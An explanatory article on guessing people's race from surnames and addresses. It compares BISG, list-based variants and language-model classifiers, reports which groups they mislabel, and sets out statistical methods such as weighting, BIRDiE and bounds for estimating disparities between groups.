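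Geography supplies the missing information. The method puts names with similar scores into clusters, then checks how common each cluster is in areas whose racial make-up is known. Suppose 1.9% of people have a name from a certain cluster in an area that is 10% Asian, and 5.5% do in an area that is 50% Asian. If the cluster is equally common among Asian people in both areas, and equally common among everyone else in both, only one pair of rates fits:

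- 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.9%
- 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1% = 5.5%

So 10% of Asian people and 1% of others have a name from this cluster. Bayes's rule then gives a probability for each person, as in BISG. Someone with one of these names has a 53% chance of being Asian in the first area (1.0 ÷ 1.9) and a 91% chance in the second (5.0 ÷ 5.5). With real data, the method uses regression to estimate the rates for each group, here 10% and 1%, from many areas at once.

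This step can correct mistakes in the lists. If people with names like Lee are no more common where many Asian people live than elsewhere, the regression will show that being in the cluster is weak evidence of being Asian, whatever the list score was. A poor list makes the probabilities less informative but doesn't by itself make them wrong.

List-powered BISG also needs a weaker assumption than BISG, which assumes that the mix of surnames within a group is the same everywhere. That assumption would fail if Hispanic residents mostly had surnames of Mexican origin in one county and surnames of Cuban origin in another. List-powered BISG would still work if both sets of surnames fell in the same cluster and that cluster was equally common among Hispanic residents of the two counties.

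Chasalow and colleagues tested it on a million voters from each state. In Florida, its average precision was close to BISG's for White voters (0.90 against 0.92) and Hispanic voters (0.80 against 0.81), lower for Black voters (0.69 against 0.74), and much lower for Asian voters (0.26 against 0.45). The list for Asian voters contained many names that other groups share. For most groups, the probabilities were about as well calibrated as BISG's. An analyst who already has the census surname table therefore gains little by replacing it with these lists.

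The method is more useful where there is no table. The 1900 census published the Asian population of each county but did not divide it into Chinese and Japanese residents. Chasalow and colleagues estimated that division from how often listed surnames appeared in each county, and their estimates had a correlation of 0.96 with the original records. The probabilities for individuals were less reliable at the high end. Of the people the method gave about a 97% chance of being Japanese, only 73% were.

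For Lebanon, they had no outside figures for where each sect lives, so they calculated them from the voter register. The test shows that surnames add information to good local figures, but it doesn't show that the method would work as well without those figures. One version of the method needs no local figures, but it assumes that nobody in one group has a surname on another group's list, which is rarely true.

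### What higher accuracy changes

In Dasanaike's Florida sample, BISG mislabelled about 51 of every 100 Black voters and Gemini about 18, a large improvement for anyone who needs a label for each person. But Gemini's one-word label looks the same whether the name was a strong clue or a weak one, so the user cannot tell which labels are likely to be wrong or give less weight to the doubtful ones. Counting the labels can still understate a gap between groups, though by less when fewer labels are wrong.

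Researchers can ask a language model for probabilities instead of a label. Chasalow and colleagues had an open model, gpt-oss-120b, estimate the chance that a voter with each surname belonged to each group, then combined these estimates with the racial make-up of the voter's area. This ranked Asian voters much better than BISG based on a surname list did, with an average precision of 0.43 against 0.26 in Florida. The probabilities were also somewhat better calibrated for White, Hispanic and Asian voters in both states.

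The language model's probabilities were less accurate than list-powered BISG's for Black voters. In North Carolina, they differed from the actual shares by 7.4 percentage points on average, compared with 3.3 for list-powered BISG. When Chasalow and colleagues used the two methods to estimate what share of Black voters in each Florida county were registered Democrats, the typical error was 7.5 points with the language model and 4.4 with list-powered BISG. A model can return "70%" instead of "Black", but an analyst would still have to check, group by group, that about 70% of the people given that probability really are Black.

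## How often are the predictions wrong, and about whom?

BISG labels most people correctly in most American files, but the people it mislabels are mainly members of minority groups, and some members are mislabelled much more often than others. Argyle and Barber (2024), in *Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records*, measured these errors in the 2018 voter files of Florida and North Carolina. They ran BISG on each voter's surname, party and census tract (a neighbourhood of a few thousand people), took the most likely label, and compared it with the race the voter had reported. The label was wrong for 15.1% of voters in Florida and 15.4% in North Carolina.

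| Self-identified race | Share of Florida voters | Mislabelled in Florida | Share of North Carolina voters | Mislabelled in North Carolina |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 64.8% | 6.7% | 71.2% | 6.9% |
| Black | 13.8% | 33.5% | 23.0% | 34.1% |
| Hispanic | 16.8% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 23.7% |
| Asian | 2.0% | 47.5% | 1.3% | 34.0% |
| Other | 2.7% | 99.7% | 1.6% | 99.4% |

Most of these errors label non-White voters as White. BISG did this to 24.7% of non-White voters in Florida and 31.6% in North Carolina. By contrast, it labelled only 2.9% of Florida's non-Black voters as Black. At these rates, about 79% of the Florida voters labelled Black were Black, but a list of them would leave out a third of the state's Black voters.

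### Minority residents of prosperous areas

Argyle and Barber then compared error rates across tracts with different median incomes. For Black voters, the error rate was close to 50% in tracts with a median income between $50,000 and $60,000, and close to 100% in the richest tracts. Black voters in North Carolina typically lived in tracts with a median income of about $48,000, so the problem extends well beyond rich tracts. BISG's errors followed a similar pattern with education, home ownership, voting and campaign donations. For white voters, the income trend was weaker and reversed, with the highest error rates in the poorest tracts.

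BISG doesn't use income, but it has to rely on the address when Black and White people share a surname, and prosperous neighbourhoods tend to be mostly White. Hispanic and Asian surnames are more distinctive, so the address matters less. Argyle and Barber found that the error rate for Hispanic voters rose only modestly with income, while the rate for Asian voters stayed near 50% at every income level.

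The Black voters whom BISG labels Black are therefore not representative of Black voters as a whole. In North Carolina, 57.7% of Black voters lived in a tract where another group was the largest, but only 32.7% of the voters labelled Black did. The voters labelled Black also lived in poorer tracts, with a median income of about $41,000. Treating them as representative would make Black voters seem poorer and more segregated than they are.

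Argyle and Barber reduced the problem but did not remove it. They fed the BISG probabilities into a second model along with each voter's age, sex, party and donation history and some facts about the neighbourhood. They trained this model on Florida voters and gave minority groups extra weight. In North Carolina, the model cut the error rate for Black voters from 34.1% to 27.1%, and nearly halved their error rate in tracts with incomes of $80,000 to $100,000. The error rate for White voters rose from 6.9% to 8.3%, and the rate for Asian voters did not fall. An analyst using this method needs a training file with self-identified race and has to assume that the patterns in that file hold elsewhere.

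### Does a language model make the same errors?

*Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* repeated the income analysis in 2026 with North Carolina voters, using the median household income of each voter's ZIP code area. BISG's error rate for Black voters rose from about 40% in the poorest areas to over 65% in the richest, an increase of 3.7 percentage points for every extra $10,000 of income. The pattern is the same as Argyle and Barber's, but the error rates are not directly comparable because Argyle and Barber gave BISG the voter's tract, while Dasanaike's main tests used the county.

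Gemini 3 Flash, the language model in the comparison, showed no statistically significant rise for Black voters. The p-value was 0.06, meaning a trend at least this strong would appear about 6% of the time if income made no difference. That is just above the usual 5% cut-off, so Gemini may still have a weaker version of the same bias. Dasanaike suggests that the model treats location less rigidly than BISG, whose formula always counts the racial make-up of the area.

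As local income rose, both methods made more errors for Hispanic voters and fewer for Asian voters. Argyle and Barber found no steady trend for Asian voters, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

### Scholars and scientists

Voter files cover only registered voters, but tests on academics show similar errors. According to Pipal, Wack and Vogel's *Who Gets Counted?* (2026), the race tools made the most errors about Black and Filipino respondents in Lockhart, King and Munsch's survey of 19,924 scholars. The tools usually label a Filipino with a Spanish surname Hispanic unless the person's neighbourhood is heavily Asian, and many academic databases contain no home address from which to identify the neighbourhood.

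The survey also covered tools that guess gender. These were wrong 3.5 times as often about women as about men, and they misclassified all 139 nonbinary respondents.

Researchers who use a high cut-off to avoid doubtful labels can end up undercounting Black people. Kozlowski, Murray and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches*, studied 1.6 million first authors of scientific articles in the United States. They first added up the probabilities from the census surname table, which put the Black share of authors at 7.2%. When they instead kept only authors whose names gave at least a 90% probability for one group, every method they tried for combining first names and surnames severely undercounted Black authors, and most also overcounted White ones.

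Many White and Hispanic surnames easily meet such a high cut-off, but few surnames common among Black Americans do. Williams falls far short, so every Black author with that name drops out. A lower cut-off includes more Black authors but also more mistakes. Two coders looked up 300 of the authors online and judged their race from photographs and websites. Their judgments supported the "Asian" labels at every probability from 70% upwards, but many "Black" labels in the 70–79% range were wrong or impossible to confirm.

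The size of the undercount Kozlowski and colleagues found is uncertain because they had no data on scientists' self-identified race. Their baseline assumes that scientists named Williams have the same racial mix as all Americans named Williams. If Black people are under-represented in science, that baseline is too high. But tests against people's own answers also suggest an undercount. In a sample of North Carolina voters from 2026, Pipal and colleagues found that BISG with surnames alone labelled 82.0% of Black voters White and only 16.7% Black. Adding the census tract raised the share labelled Black to 62.8%.

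Names missing from the tables cause further errors. Nearly 19% of the articles that Kozlowski and colleagues studied had a first author whose surname was not in the census table. Many of these authors were probably recent immigrants. Some researchers fill such gaps with the national racial mix, which would undercount Asian scientists because it is only 5% Asian, while about a quarter of the authors whose surnames were in the table were Asian. Dropping the unmatched authors would also undercount Asian scientists. *Can We Trust Race Prediction?* cites African and Eastern European surnames as other examples of missing names.

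### People who don't fit the categories

The predictions are wrong most often for multiracial people and Native Americans. Outside a few communities, neither the surname nor the neighbourhood makes "Native American" or "multiracial" the most likely label. Argyle and Barber found that BISG mislabelled more than 99% of the voters in the "Other" category, which covered everyone who was not White, Black, Hispanic or Asian.

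Some researchers leave these groups out. *Racial and ethnic disparities in workers’ compensation claims rates* used BISG on injured workers in Washington state but did not report results for Native American or multiracial workers, because the estimates had been less reliable for them in earlier tests. Kozlowski and colleagues dropped both groups for the same reason. This avoids publishing poor figures, but researchers then cannot find disparities that affect these groups.

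*Misracialization of Indigenous people in population health and mortality studies* points out that Native Americans are more likely than other groups to identify with more than one race, so any rule that assigns each person a single race affects them most. *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* cites a study that found the wrong race recorded for over 80% of self-identified American Indians and Alaska Natives in datasets from 24 states and Puerto Rico. Those datasets used several methods to record race, so guesses from names account for only some of the errors.

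Published accuracy figures often exclude such people too. Pipal and colleagues sampled 19,998 voters, 2,000 of whom had chosen something other than White, Black, Hispanic or Asian. The main accuracy scores leave out these 2,000 because none of the tools could return the right answer for them. The best single tool, a neural network called pyethnicity, scored 78.5% on everyone else. If the 2,000 count as errors, its score falls to about 71%.

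Errors about people of Middle Eastern origin may not show up at all. An Arab American may tick "White" on a form with no better option. If BISG then predicts "White", that counts as correct, even if the person would have chosen another category had it been offered. Pipal and colleagues let the language models answer "Middle Eastern" but counted that answer as a missing label because it was not one of the four groups they were scoring.

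Women who take a spouse's surname are also harder to classify. Argyle and Barber found that BISG was especially likely to be wrong about minority women, and they point to name changes after interracial marriages as the likely cause. In a test on small-business borrowers, *Can We Trust Race Prediction?* found people named Gray, Middleton and Ross who said they were Asian. Marriage, adoption or a White father could explain such cases. The test also found people named Kaur and Vuong who said they were White.

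### Why overall accuracy misleads

Suppose an analyst tries three tools on a town with 900 White residents and 100 Black residents. Tool A labels everyone White. Tool B correctly labels 873 White residents and 50 Black residents. Tool C correctly labels 810 White residents and 80 Black residents.

| | Tool A | Tool B | Tool C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 90.0% | 92.3% | 89.0% |
| White residents labelled correctly | 100% | 97% | 90% |
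| Black residents labelled correctly | 0% | 50% | 80% |
| Residents labelled Black | 0 | 77 | 170 |
| Of those, share who are Black | – | 65% | 47% |

Tool A has higher overall accuracy than Tool C but identifies no Black residents. Tool B has the highest overall accuracy but mislabels half of the Black residents. Tool C finds the most Black residents, but more than half of the people it labels Black are White. No single percentage can show all of this, so an analyst needs at least two figures for each group: the share of its members who get the right label, and the share of people with that label who belong to the group.

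Accuracy can mislead in real tests too. *Can We Trust Race Prediction?* tested BISG on a sample of 200,000 borrowers whose racial mix roughly matched the country's. Among those whose surnames were in the table, BISG was 91.5% accurate at telling Black borrowers from everyone else, but labelling nobody Black would have been about 87% accurate. BISG identified only 67.5% of the Black borrowers, and 68.9% of the borrowers it labelled Black were Black.

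Some studies instead report a concordance statistic, which can sound even better. *Trends in medical debt in the United States* cites 0.93 for Black borrowers. This means there is a 93% chance that BISG gives a randomly chosen Black borrower a higher probability of being Black than it gives a randomly chosen borrower of another race. Because the statistic measures ranking, a Black resident of a mostly White suburb may have a 17% probability of being Black, well above most of the neighbours, and still be labelled White. The debt study gave each borrower the most likely label, and the concordance statistic doesn't show how many of those labels were wrong.

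Language models also sometimes decline to answer. In the tests by Pipal and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, was right about 89.3% of the voters it labelled, the highest score of any tool, but it labelled only half of the voters. It refused some requests and answered "Unknown" to many others, leaving 75.0% of Black voters, 67.5% of White voters and 18.2% of Hispanic voters without a label. It correctly labelled 16.8% of all the Black voters in the sample, almost exactly the same share as BISG did using surnames alone.

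Haiku was mostly labelling the easy names. On the voters that both tools labelled, pyethnicity was slightly more accurate, at 90.0%. In a trial with 200 voters, two other prompts raised the share Haiku labelled from 50% to 82%, but its accuracy on the voters it labelled fell from 80% to about 60%. The Black voters it marked "Unknown" were older than Black voters in general, with an average age of 55 compared with 50, so the people missing from its results were not a random selection.

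### What an error means to the person

If a Black woman named Johnson lives in a suburb where nearly everyone is White, BISG labels her White. Mistakes like this may partly cancel out in a group total, but adding a million more people to the file would not correct her label.

Running the software again doesn't help either. When Pipal and colleagues put 200 names through Haiku more than once, every label came back the same. A second tool may well repeat the first one's mistake, because it works from much of the same evidence. Among the voters Haiku labelled, it was correct for 98.3% of those whom BISG with surnames alone had got right, but only 57.5% of those whom BISG had got wrong. The three language models did even worse on the voters whom pyethnicity had got wrong, correctly labelling between 11% and 21% of those they labelled. A bank, a hospital and an insurer could each run their own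 software on the surgeon's name and all record her as White.

This is why Kozlowski and colleagues say researchers should use inferred race only to study groups, never as a fact about a person. According to the workers' compensation study, BISG was also not designed to assign a race to individual records. Correcting the surgeon's label requires better information about her, and the obvious way to get it is to ask her.

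## How can a tool that is wrong about people still measure a gap between groups?

If 1,000 people each have an 80% chance of being Black and the probabilities are calibrated, about 200 of them are not Black. An analyst can't tell which 200, but doesn't need to know that to count the group. Measuring how the group fares is harder. If a city turned down 260 of the 1,000 for a grant, the analyst also needs to know how many of those 260 were Black, which the data don't show. Each method of estimating a gap relies on an assumption to fill in that number.

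### Counting the members of a group

Adding up probabilities usually counts a group more accurately than adding up labels, because the most likely label tends to be the largest group's. In the Florida test by Chasalow and colleagues, using probabilities instead of labels cut the average error in estimates of five groups' shares of the electorate from 2.3 percentage points to 1.0.

Probabilities calibrated for the whole country may not be calibrated for a narrower group, such as scientists. In such cases, McCartan and colleagues advise analysts to replace the national racial mix in the BISG formula with the best available figure for the group they are studying.

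### Three estimates of the same gap

Suppose a city turns down 30% of Black applicants and 10% of White applicants for a housing grant, a gap of 20 percentage points. The city does not record race. Of the 2,000 applicants, half have the surname X and half have the surname Y. Black applicants make up 80% of those named X and 20% of those named Y. Among applicants of the same race, surname makes no difference to the chance of being turned down.

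The city turns down 240 of the 800 Black applicants named X and 20 of the 200 White ones. The analyst sees only the total of 260, or 26%. Among applicants named Y, the city turns down 60 of the 200 Black applicants and 80 of the 800 White ones, or 14% overall.

With hard classification, the analyst labels everyone named X Black and everyone named Y White. The estimated gap is 26 minus 14, or 12 points.

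With *weighting*, the analyst counts each person named X as 0.8 of a Black applicant and 0.2 of a White one, and does the reverse for Y. The estimated refusal rates are:

- Black: 0.8 × 26% + 0.2 × 14% = 23.6%
- White: 0.2 × 26% + 0.8 × 14% = 16.4%

That gives a gap of 7.2 points, which is even further from the true gap. Weighting treats the rejected applicants named X as 80% Black, like everyone else with that name, so it counts 208 of the 260 as Black. The real number is 240, because the city turns down Black applicants more often.

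The analyst can instead solve for the two true rates, B and W, as in the car-loan example:

- 0.8 × B + 0.2 × W = 26%
- 0.2 × B + 0.8 × W = 14%

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.6 × (B − W) = 12 points, so the gap is 20 points. Adding them gives B + W = 40%, so B is 30% and W is 10%.

| | Black refusal rate | White refusal rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
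| Labels | 26% | 14% | 12 points |
| Weighting | 23.6% | 16.4% | 7.2 points |
| Solving the equations | 30% | 10% | 20 points |

All three methods start from the same perfectly calibrated probabilities, so calibration alone does not guarantee a correct estimate of the gap. Some organisations avoid labels for privacy reasons. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes a system that keeps probabilities for six groups and never assigns anyone a race. Its developers had to rework the usual disparity formulas to accept probabilities, and they warn that errors in BISG can carry through to the final estimates.

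### Why labels shrink a gap

Let *e* be the share of people labelled Black who are really White, and *f* the share of people labelled White who are really Black. If the outcome depends only on race, the average outcomes for the two labels are:

- Labelled Black: (1 − e) × B + e × W
- Labelled White: f × B + (1 − f) × W

Subtracting the second from the first gives (1 − e − f) × (B − W). The measured gap is smaller than the true gap by a fraction equal to the sum of the two error rates. In the city, both error rates are 20%, so the measured gap is 60% of the true gap, or 12 points instead of 20. Chasalow and colleagues derive this rule for people living in one area. The measured gap equals the true gap only if every label is correct or there is no true gap.

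The reduction can be large even for a fairly accurate tool. At the error rates that Argyle and Barber found in Florida, about 21% of the voters labelled Black were not Black, and about 5% of the voters not labelled Black were Black. If an outcome depended only on race, using these labels would make the measured gap between Black voters and everyone else about a quarter smaller than the true gap.

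Weighting preserves a share of the gap equal to the variance of the race probabilities divided by p × (1 − p), where p is the group's share of the file. In the city, that share is 0.09 ÷ 0.25, or 36%. It approaches 100% only when nearly everyone's probability is close to 0 or 1.

Auditors often use regression to compare groups while holding other factors constant, but it has the same problem if they enter a guessed label as if it were the person's race. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* shows that the estimate for each label is then a weighted mixture of the true effects for all the groups whose members received that label. This mixing tends to pull estimated gaps towards the majority group. More data makes the estimates more precise but does not remove the distortion, because the regression is still measuring differences between labels.

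The paper also tested labels on real data by linking North Carolina voters' self-identified race to car insurance premiums in their ZIP codes. Labels made some gaps look smaller and others larger. The labelling errors varied with the racial make-up and economic conditions of the ZIP code, and they were still correlated with premiums after the regression controlled for other factors. The simple rule doesn't account for this, because it assumes people of the same race have the same average outcome whichever label they receive.

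### How cut-offs can exaggerate a gap

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives two examples of labels overstating a gap. Suppose a rich neighbourhood has 70 White and 30 Black loan applicants, and a poor one has 30 White and 70 Black applicants. A bank approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so it approves 70% of White applicants and 30% of Black applicants, a gap of 40 points. An analyst who guesses race from neighbourhood, using a 50% cut-off, labels everyone in the rich neighbourhood White and everyone in the poor one Black, and so reports a gap of 100 points.

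Weighting gives the right answer here because White and Black neighbours get the same treatment. The estimated White approval rate is 0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 0%, or 70%. Solving two equations gives impossible approval rates of 175% for White applicants and −75% for Black applicants, because the equations assume that Black applicants have the same approval rate in both neighbourhoods, which is false here.

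In the second example, the bank favours Black applicants over their White neighbours. It approves 80% of Black and 70% of White applicants in the rich area, and 30% of Black and 20% of White applicants in the poor one. White applicants are still approved more often overall, by 55% to 45%, because more of them live in the rich area. Both methods overstate this 10-point gap: labels give 46 points and weighting gives 18.4.

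Chen and colleagues then used about 17 million real mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 that stated the applicant's race. They guessed race from the census tract alone because the public records contain no names. Labeling each applicant with a single race overstated the gaps in approval between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while weighting applicants by their probability of belonging to each race understated them. Labeling overstated the gaps mainly because lenders approved Black and Hispanic applicants less often in tracts where their group was concentrated, and those were the applicants who were labeled Black or Hispanic.

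Raising the cut-off made the overstatement worse. It also increased the share of applicants without a label, from 6.5% at a 50% cut-off to 63% at a 90% cut-off. A low cut-off came closer to the truth, but only because two opposing biases happened to offset each other. An analyst would have no grounds to expect a 50% cut-off to work as well on another file.

The error from weighting is easier to predict because it has a single source. Chen and colleagues prove that, in a large file, the estimated rate for a group differs from the true rate by:

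−(average covariance between group membership and outcome) ÷ (group's share of the file)

The covariance here measures how strongly race and the outcome are still related among people with the same name and address. In the grant example, 80% of applicants named X are Black, 26% are rejected, and 24% are both. If race and rejection were unrelated among them, 20.8% would be both (0.8 × 26%). The covariance is the difference, 3.2 points or 0.032, and it is the same for Y. Dividing it by the Black share of applicants, one half, gives 6.4 points, exactly the amount by which weighting understated the Black rejection rate.

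### Two opposite assumptions

Weighting is correct if race makes no difference to the outcome among people with the same name and address. Solving the equations is correct if the name makes no difference among people of the same race. McCartan and colleagues illustrate these assumptions with party registration. Weighting requires White and Black voters named Smith in the same area to be equally likely to register as Democrats. Solving the equations within that area requires White voters named Smith and White voters named Thomas to be equally likely to register as Democrats. The second assumption is much more believable, because race can affect how people vote in many ways that have nothing to do with their names.

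The city's records can't show which assumption is right. Suppose a clerk sees only the grant applicants' surnames and turns down 26% of those named X and 14% of those named Y, whatever their race. The records would look the same as before, but the true refusal rates would be 23.6% for Black applicants and 16.4% for White ones. Weighting would give the correct gap, while solving the equations would give one nearly three times as large.

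McCartan and colleagues prove that, within one area, weighting and solving the equations by least squares almost never give the same answer. They agree only if the probabilities separate the groups perfectly or weighting finds no difference between the groups. The analyst therefore has to know how the outcome arose. Weighting suits decisions made by an algorithm if the analyst knows all its inputs and uses them to estimate race. It also suits decisions a manager makes from application forms without knowing the applicants' race, if the analyst has all the information on the forms. But few outcomes are that simple. Debt and home ownership, for example, depend on a lifetime of circumstances that no form records.

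### How BIRDiE works

McCartan and colleagues built a method called Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE), which assumes that the outcome is unrelated to surname among people of the same race who live in the same place and share any other characteristics in the analysis. Surname then serves as an *instrumental variable*, which here means a variable that carries information about a person's race but has no separate connection with the outcome.

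BIRDiE takes ordinary BISG probabilities as its input. It compares people with different surnames in the same place rather than people in different neighbourhoods, which avoids the mistake in the bank example. A county may have thousands of surnames, each supplying an equation, but only five or six racial groups, so there are far more equations than unknowns.

The method can start from a rough estimate of each group's rate and improve it in rounds. In the grant example, weighting gives starting values of 23.6% and 16.4%. If Black applicants are more likely to be rejected, a rejected applicant is more likely to be Black than the surname alone suggests. The first round raises the probability that a rejected applicant named X is Black from 80% to 85%, and lowers it to 79% for a successful one. Weighting by these new probabilities widens the estimated gap from 7.2 points to 11.7. Repeating the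 two steps brings the gap to 20 points and the probabilities to 92% for a rejected applicant named X and 76% for a successful one.

Ordinary least squares, the standard way of fitting a regression, can solve the same equations in one step. Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), affiliated with the fair-lending company Stratyfy, set out this approach in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*. The method is simple, but McCartan and colleagues note that it can produce impossible rates, such as an approval rate below zero, especially in small areas. BIRDiE produces only possible rates, and some versions make the estimates for small areas more stable by using data from other areas.

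Fisher and colleagues tested their approach by measuring the ratio of the Black approval rate to the White one in partly simulated data based on 2023 Los Angeles mortgage applications. The typical error was 10.6 percentage points when they weighted by standard BISG probabilities and 2.2 with their method. They had also adjusted the race probabilities for applicants' incomes, so the new estimator doesn't account for all of the improvement.

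Their basic version combines people from different places and fails if place affects the outcome directly. They cite a simulation by Pace in which least squares correctly measured a fee based on race, but not one based on the median income of the neighbourhood. One remedy is to ignore addresses and estimate race from surnames alone, but this makes the result less precise.

All of these methods work poorly when surnames are weak predictors of race. If 55% of people named X and 45% of those named Y were Black, the city's refusal rates for the two names would be 21% and 19%. To find the gap between the groups, the analyst would divide the 2-point difference by 0.1. If chance moved that difference by one point, the estimated gap would change by 10 points, compared with 1.7 points in the original example. This problem is most likely to arise when comparing Black and White Americans, who share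 many surnames. Overcoming it requires a large file.

### A test against self-identified race

McCartan and colleagues tested BIRDiE on North Carolina's October 2022 voter file, which lists both party and self-identified race. They estimated race from surname and county, then compared how often Black and White voters registered as Democrats.

| | Estimated gap in Democratic registration |
|---|---|
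| Self-identified race | 54.6 points |
| Weighting | 16.8 points |
| Most likely label | 26.5 points |
| BIRDiE | 48.9 points |

Weighting captured less than a third of the gap, although the most likely label was correct for 76.2% of voters. BIRDiE removed about 85% of weighting's error but still underestimated the gap by 5.7 points, which would be a serious error in a study of a smaller gap.

A link between surnames and party among voters of the same race could cause some of the remaining error. To look for one, McCartan and colleagues sorted surnames into nine groups, such as names common among families who arrived in the same wave of European immigration. Voters with names such as Smith, Williams and Brown were more likely to be Republicans than BIRDiE predicted from their race and county, but most of the correlations were only around 0.01. Adding the nine groups to the model changed the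 estimated registration rates by 1.0 point on average and by 3.6 points at most. The check would miss any link between surname and outcome that doesn't follow these broad groupings.

### Who claims the mortgage interest deduction?

American homeowners can deduct mortgage interest from their taxable income only if they itemise their deductions, and roughly 90% of taxpayers don't. The Treasury estimates that the deduction cost about $25 billion in 2019. Some legal scholars have argued that it mainly benefits White taxpayers, but nobody could check this directly because tax returns do not record race.

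McCartan and colleagues applied BIRDiE to a random 10% of individual tax returns for 2019, about 17 million returns. They used the surname of the main filer on each return and, where they could match the address, the ZIP code area.

| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share claiming the deduction | 10.6% | 6.5% | 4.6% | 12% |
| Average deduction among claimants | $13,500 | $9,700 | $13,000 | $17,300 |
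| Average across all filers | $1,400 | $600 | $600 | $2,100 |

White filers were more than twice as likely as Hispanic filers to claim the deduction, and Asian filers were the most likely to claim it. Counting filers who didn't claim it, the average deduction was the same for Black and Hispanic filers, because Black filers claimed more often but Hispanic filers who claimed deducted larger amounts.

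McCartan and colleagues then asked how much of the difference in claim rates came from home ownership. They calculated what share of each group would claim if its members with mortgages claimed as often as White filers with mortgages. For Black filers, this roughly matched the actual rate, so having fewer mortgages could explain the gap in claiming. For Hispanic filers, the actual rate was 2.5 points lower than the calculated one. Even if the gap in home ownership closed, many Hispanic homeowners might still go without the benefit, perhaps because they have too few other deductions to make itemising worthwhile. The mortgage figures came from the 2010 census and may have been out of date by 2019.

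Researchers are not currently allowed to link these tax records to individual census answers, so nobody can check the estimates as McCartan and colleagues did in North Carolina. The figures for Asian filers are probably the least reliable. An Asian American named Gupta is likely to have a higher income than other Asian Americans, and income affects the size of a mortgage, so surname may be related to the deduction even among Asian Americans.

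### When the name itself affects the outcome

BIRDiE's assumption fails if officials or employers discriminate by name. If a landlord turns away a Black applicant named Washington but accepts a Black applicant named Smith, surname affects the outcome among people of the same race. The clerk in the grant example does the same, and solving the equations there gave a gap of 20 points instead of 7.2. McCartan and colleagues also note that if campaigns use surnames to decide which voters to contact, a surname may affect whether someone votes.

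A family's country of origin can also distort the measured gap, because it influences both surnames and outcomes. Adding surname groups to the model, as in the North Carolina check, can reduce this distortion, but it can't fully correct for discrimination by name if employers react differently to names in the same group.

Weighting is not always a safe alternative. It handles discrimination by name, but only if race has no other effect on the outcome. If an employer both favours certain surnames on application forms and treats Black candidates worse at interview, neither assumption holds.

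### What the data show without either assumption

Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, work out how much an analyst can learn without any such assumption. They prove that, however many records the analyst has, names and addresses alone can't determine a gap unless they predict either race or the outcome perfectly. The analyst can still calculate the full range of gaps that fit the data.

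In the grant example, the city turned down 260 people named X. Only 200 people with that name are White, so at least 60 of those turned down were Black, and all 260 may have been. The city also turned down 140 people named Y, and anywhere from none to all of them may have been Black. So it turned down between 60 and 400 Black applicants out of 1,000.

At one extreme, the city could have turned down 6% of Black applicants and 34% of White ones, and at the other, 40% of Black applicants and no White ones. The gap could therefore be anything from 28 points in favour of Black applicants to 40 points against them. The 7.2 points from weighting and the 20 points from solving the equations are both in that range.

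Kallus and colleagues found similarly wide ranges in a sample of 14,903 mortgage applications, where they estimated race from county, income or both. Every range included both the true gap in approval and a gap of zero. Adding income to county barely narrowed the ranges. The range based on income alone became narrower when they assumed that the relationship between race and approval changes only gradually with income. This narrower range suggested that lenders approved White applicants about as often as Black applicants or more often, but it did not show how large the gap was. The data did not include surnames, which would probably have narrowed the ranges further.

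Better predictors can make the ranges useful. Kallus and colleagues also studied 4,891 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies widely between patients. They predicted race from genetic variants that are also closely related to the dose a patient needs. Among patients who needed a high dose, the dosing algorithm was less likely to recommend one for Asian patients, and the range alone was enough to show this. The comparison between Black and White patients remained uncertain. Names and addresses are usually weaker evidence of race than these genetic variants, so an analyst who makes no assumptions often cannot say which group fares worse.

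### Adding people whose race is known

An analyst who knows the race of some people in the file has to assume less. In *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved*, Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues (2024) show how to use such data to correct the probabilities. They test a set of probabilities for *mean consistency*, which means that among people with a given outcome, the average probability of being Black equals the share who are Black.

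Surname probabilities fail this test in the grant example. Of the 400 applicants the city turned down, 75% were Black, but their surname probabilities average only 59%. Of the 1,600 successful applicants, 44% were Black, but the probabilities average 48%. The two errors cancel out across the whole file, so the probabilities still give the right total number of Black applicants. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues prove that if the average is right for each outcome, the estimated gap will be right too.

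Their first method, contextual BISG, estimates each area's racial mix separately for each outcome. It combines the known cases with the census counts, then adds the surname information as BISG does. In an area with no known cases, it relies on the census. The method still assumes that surname is unrelated to outcome among people of the same race.

They tried it on about 200,000 North Carolina voters, using half to learn how race related to party and the other half for testing. Its estimates of each party's racial make-up were close to perfect, while those from standard BISG and two of its extensions were consistently too high or too low, particularly for minority groups. Their second method feeds BISG probabilities into a machine-learning model along with the outcome and other facts about the person. In a file of about 1.5 million mortgage applications from five states, it estimated approval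 rates more accurately than weighting did. However, the file had no names, so the BISG probabilities used only census tracts.

These tests favored the new methods, which learned from half or more of the same file. An analyst with a random sample that large could calculate the gap directly from the known cases. The methods would be more useful if a few hundred known cases were enough, or if data from one lender worked for another. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues suggest that companies could ask customers about race after making their decisions, so the answers could not affect those decisions.

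### Why the correction does not work for one person

Errors about individuals don't simply cancel out, which is why weighting and labels both understated the city's gap. But their effect on a group's figure depends on how common they are, so an analyst can calculate that from the probabilities and correct the figure.

Neither the probabilities nor anything else in the file can show which guesses are wrong. Even after all the corrections, a rejected applicant named X has a 92% chance of being Black, so about one in 13 such applicants is White.

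## What has been learned by measuring groups this way?

The best-known finding from name-based inference is that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited Black taxpayers at roughly three to five times the rate of everyone else, even though it doesn't know anyone's race. Researchers have also used these methods to fill gaps in COVID-19 records, compare the care that Medicare patients receive and study how groups vote. The most convincing studies used large files where race was missing or unreliable and no better source was available, and none of them treated anyone differently because of a guess about their race.

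### The tax audit study

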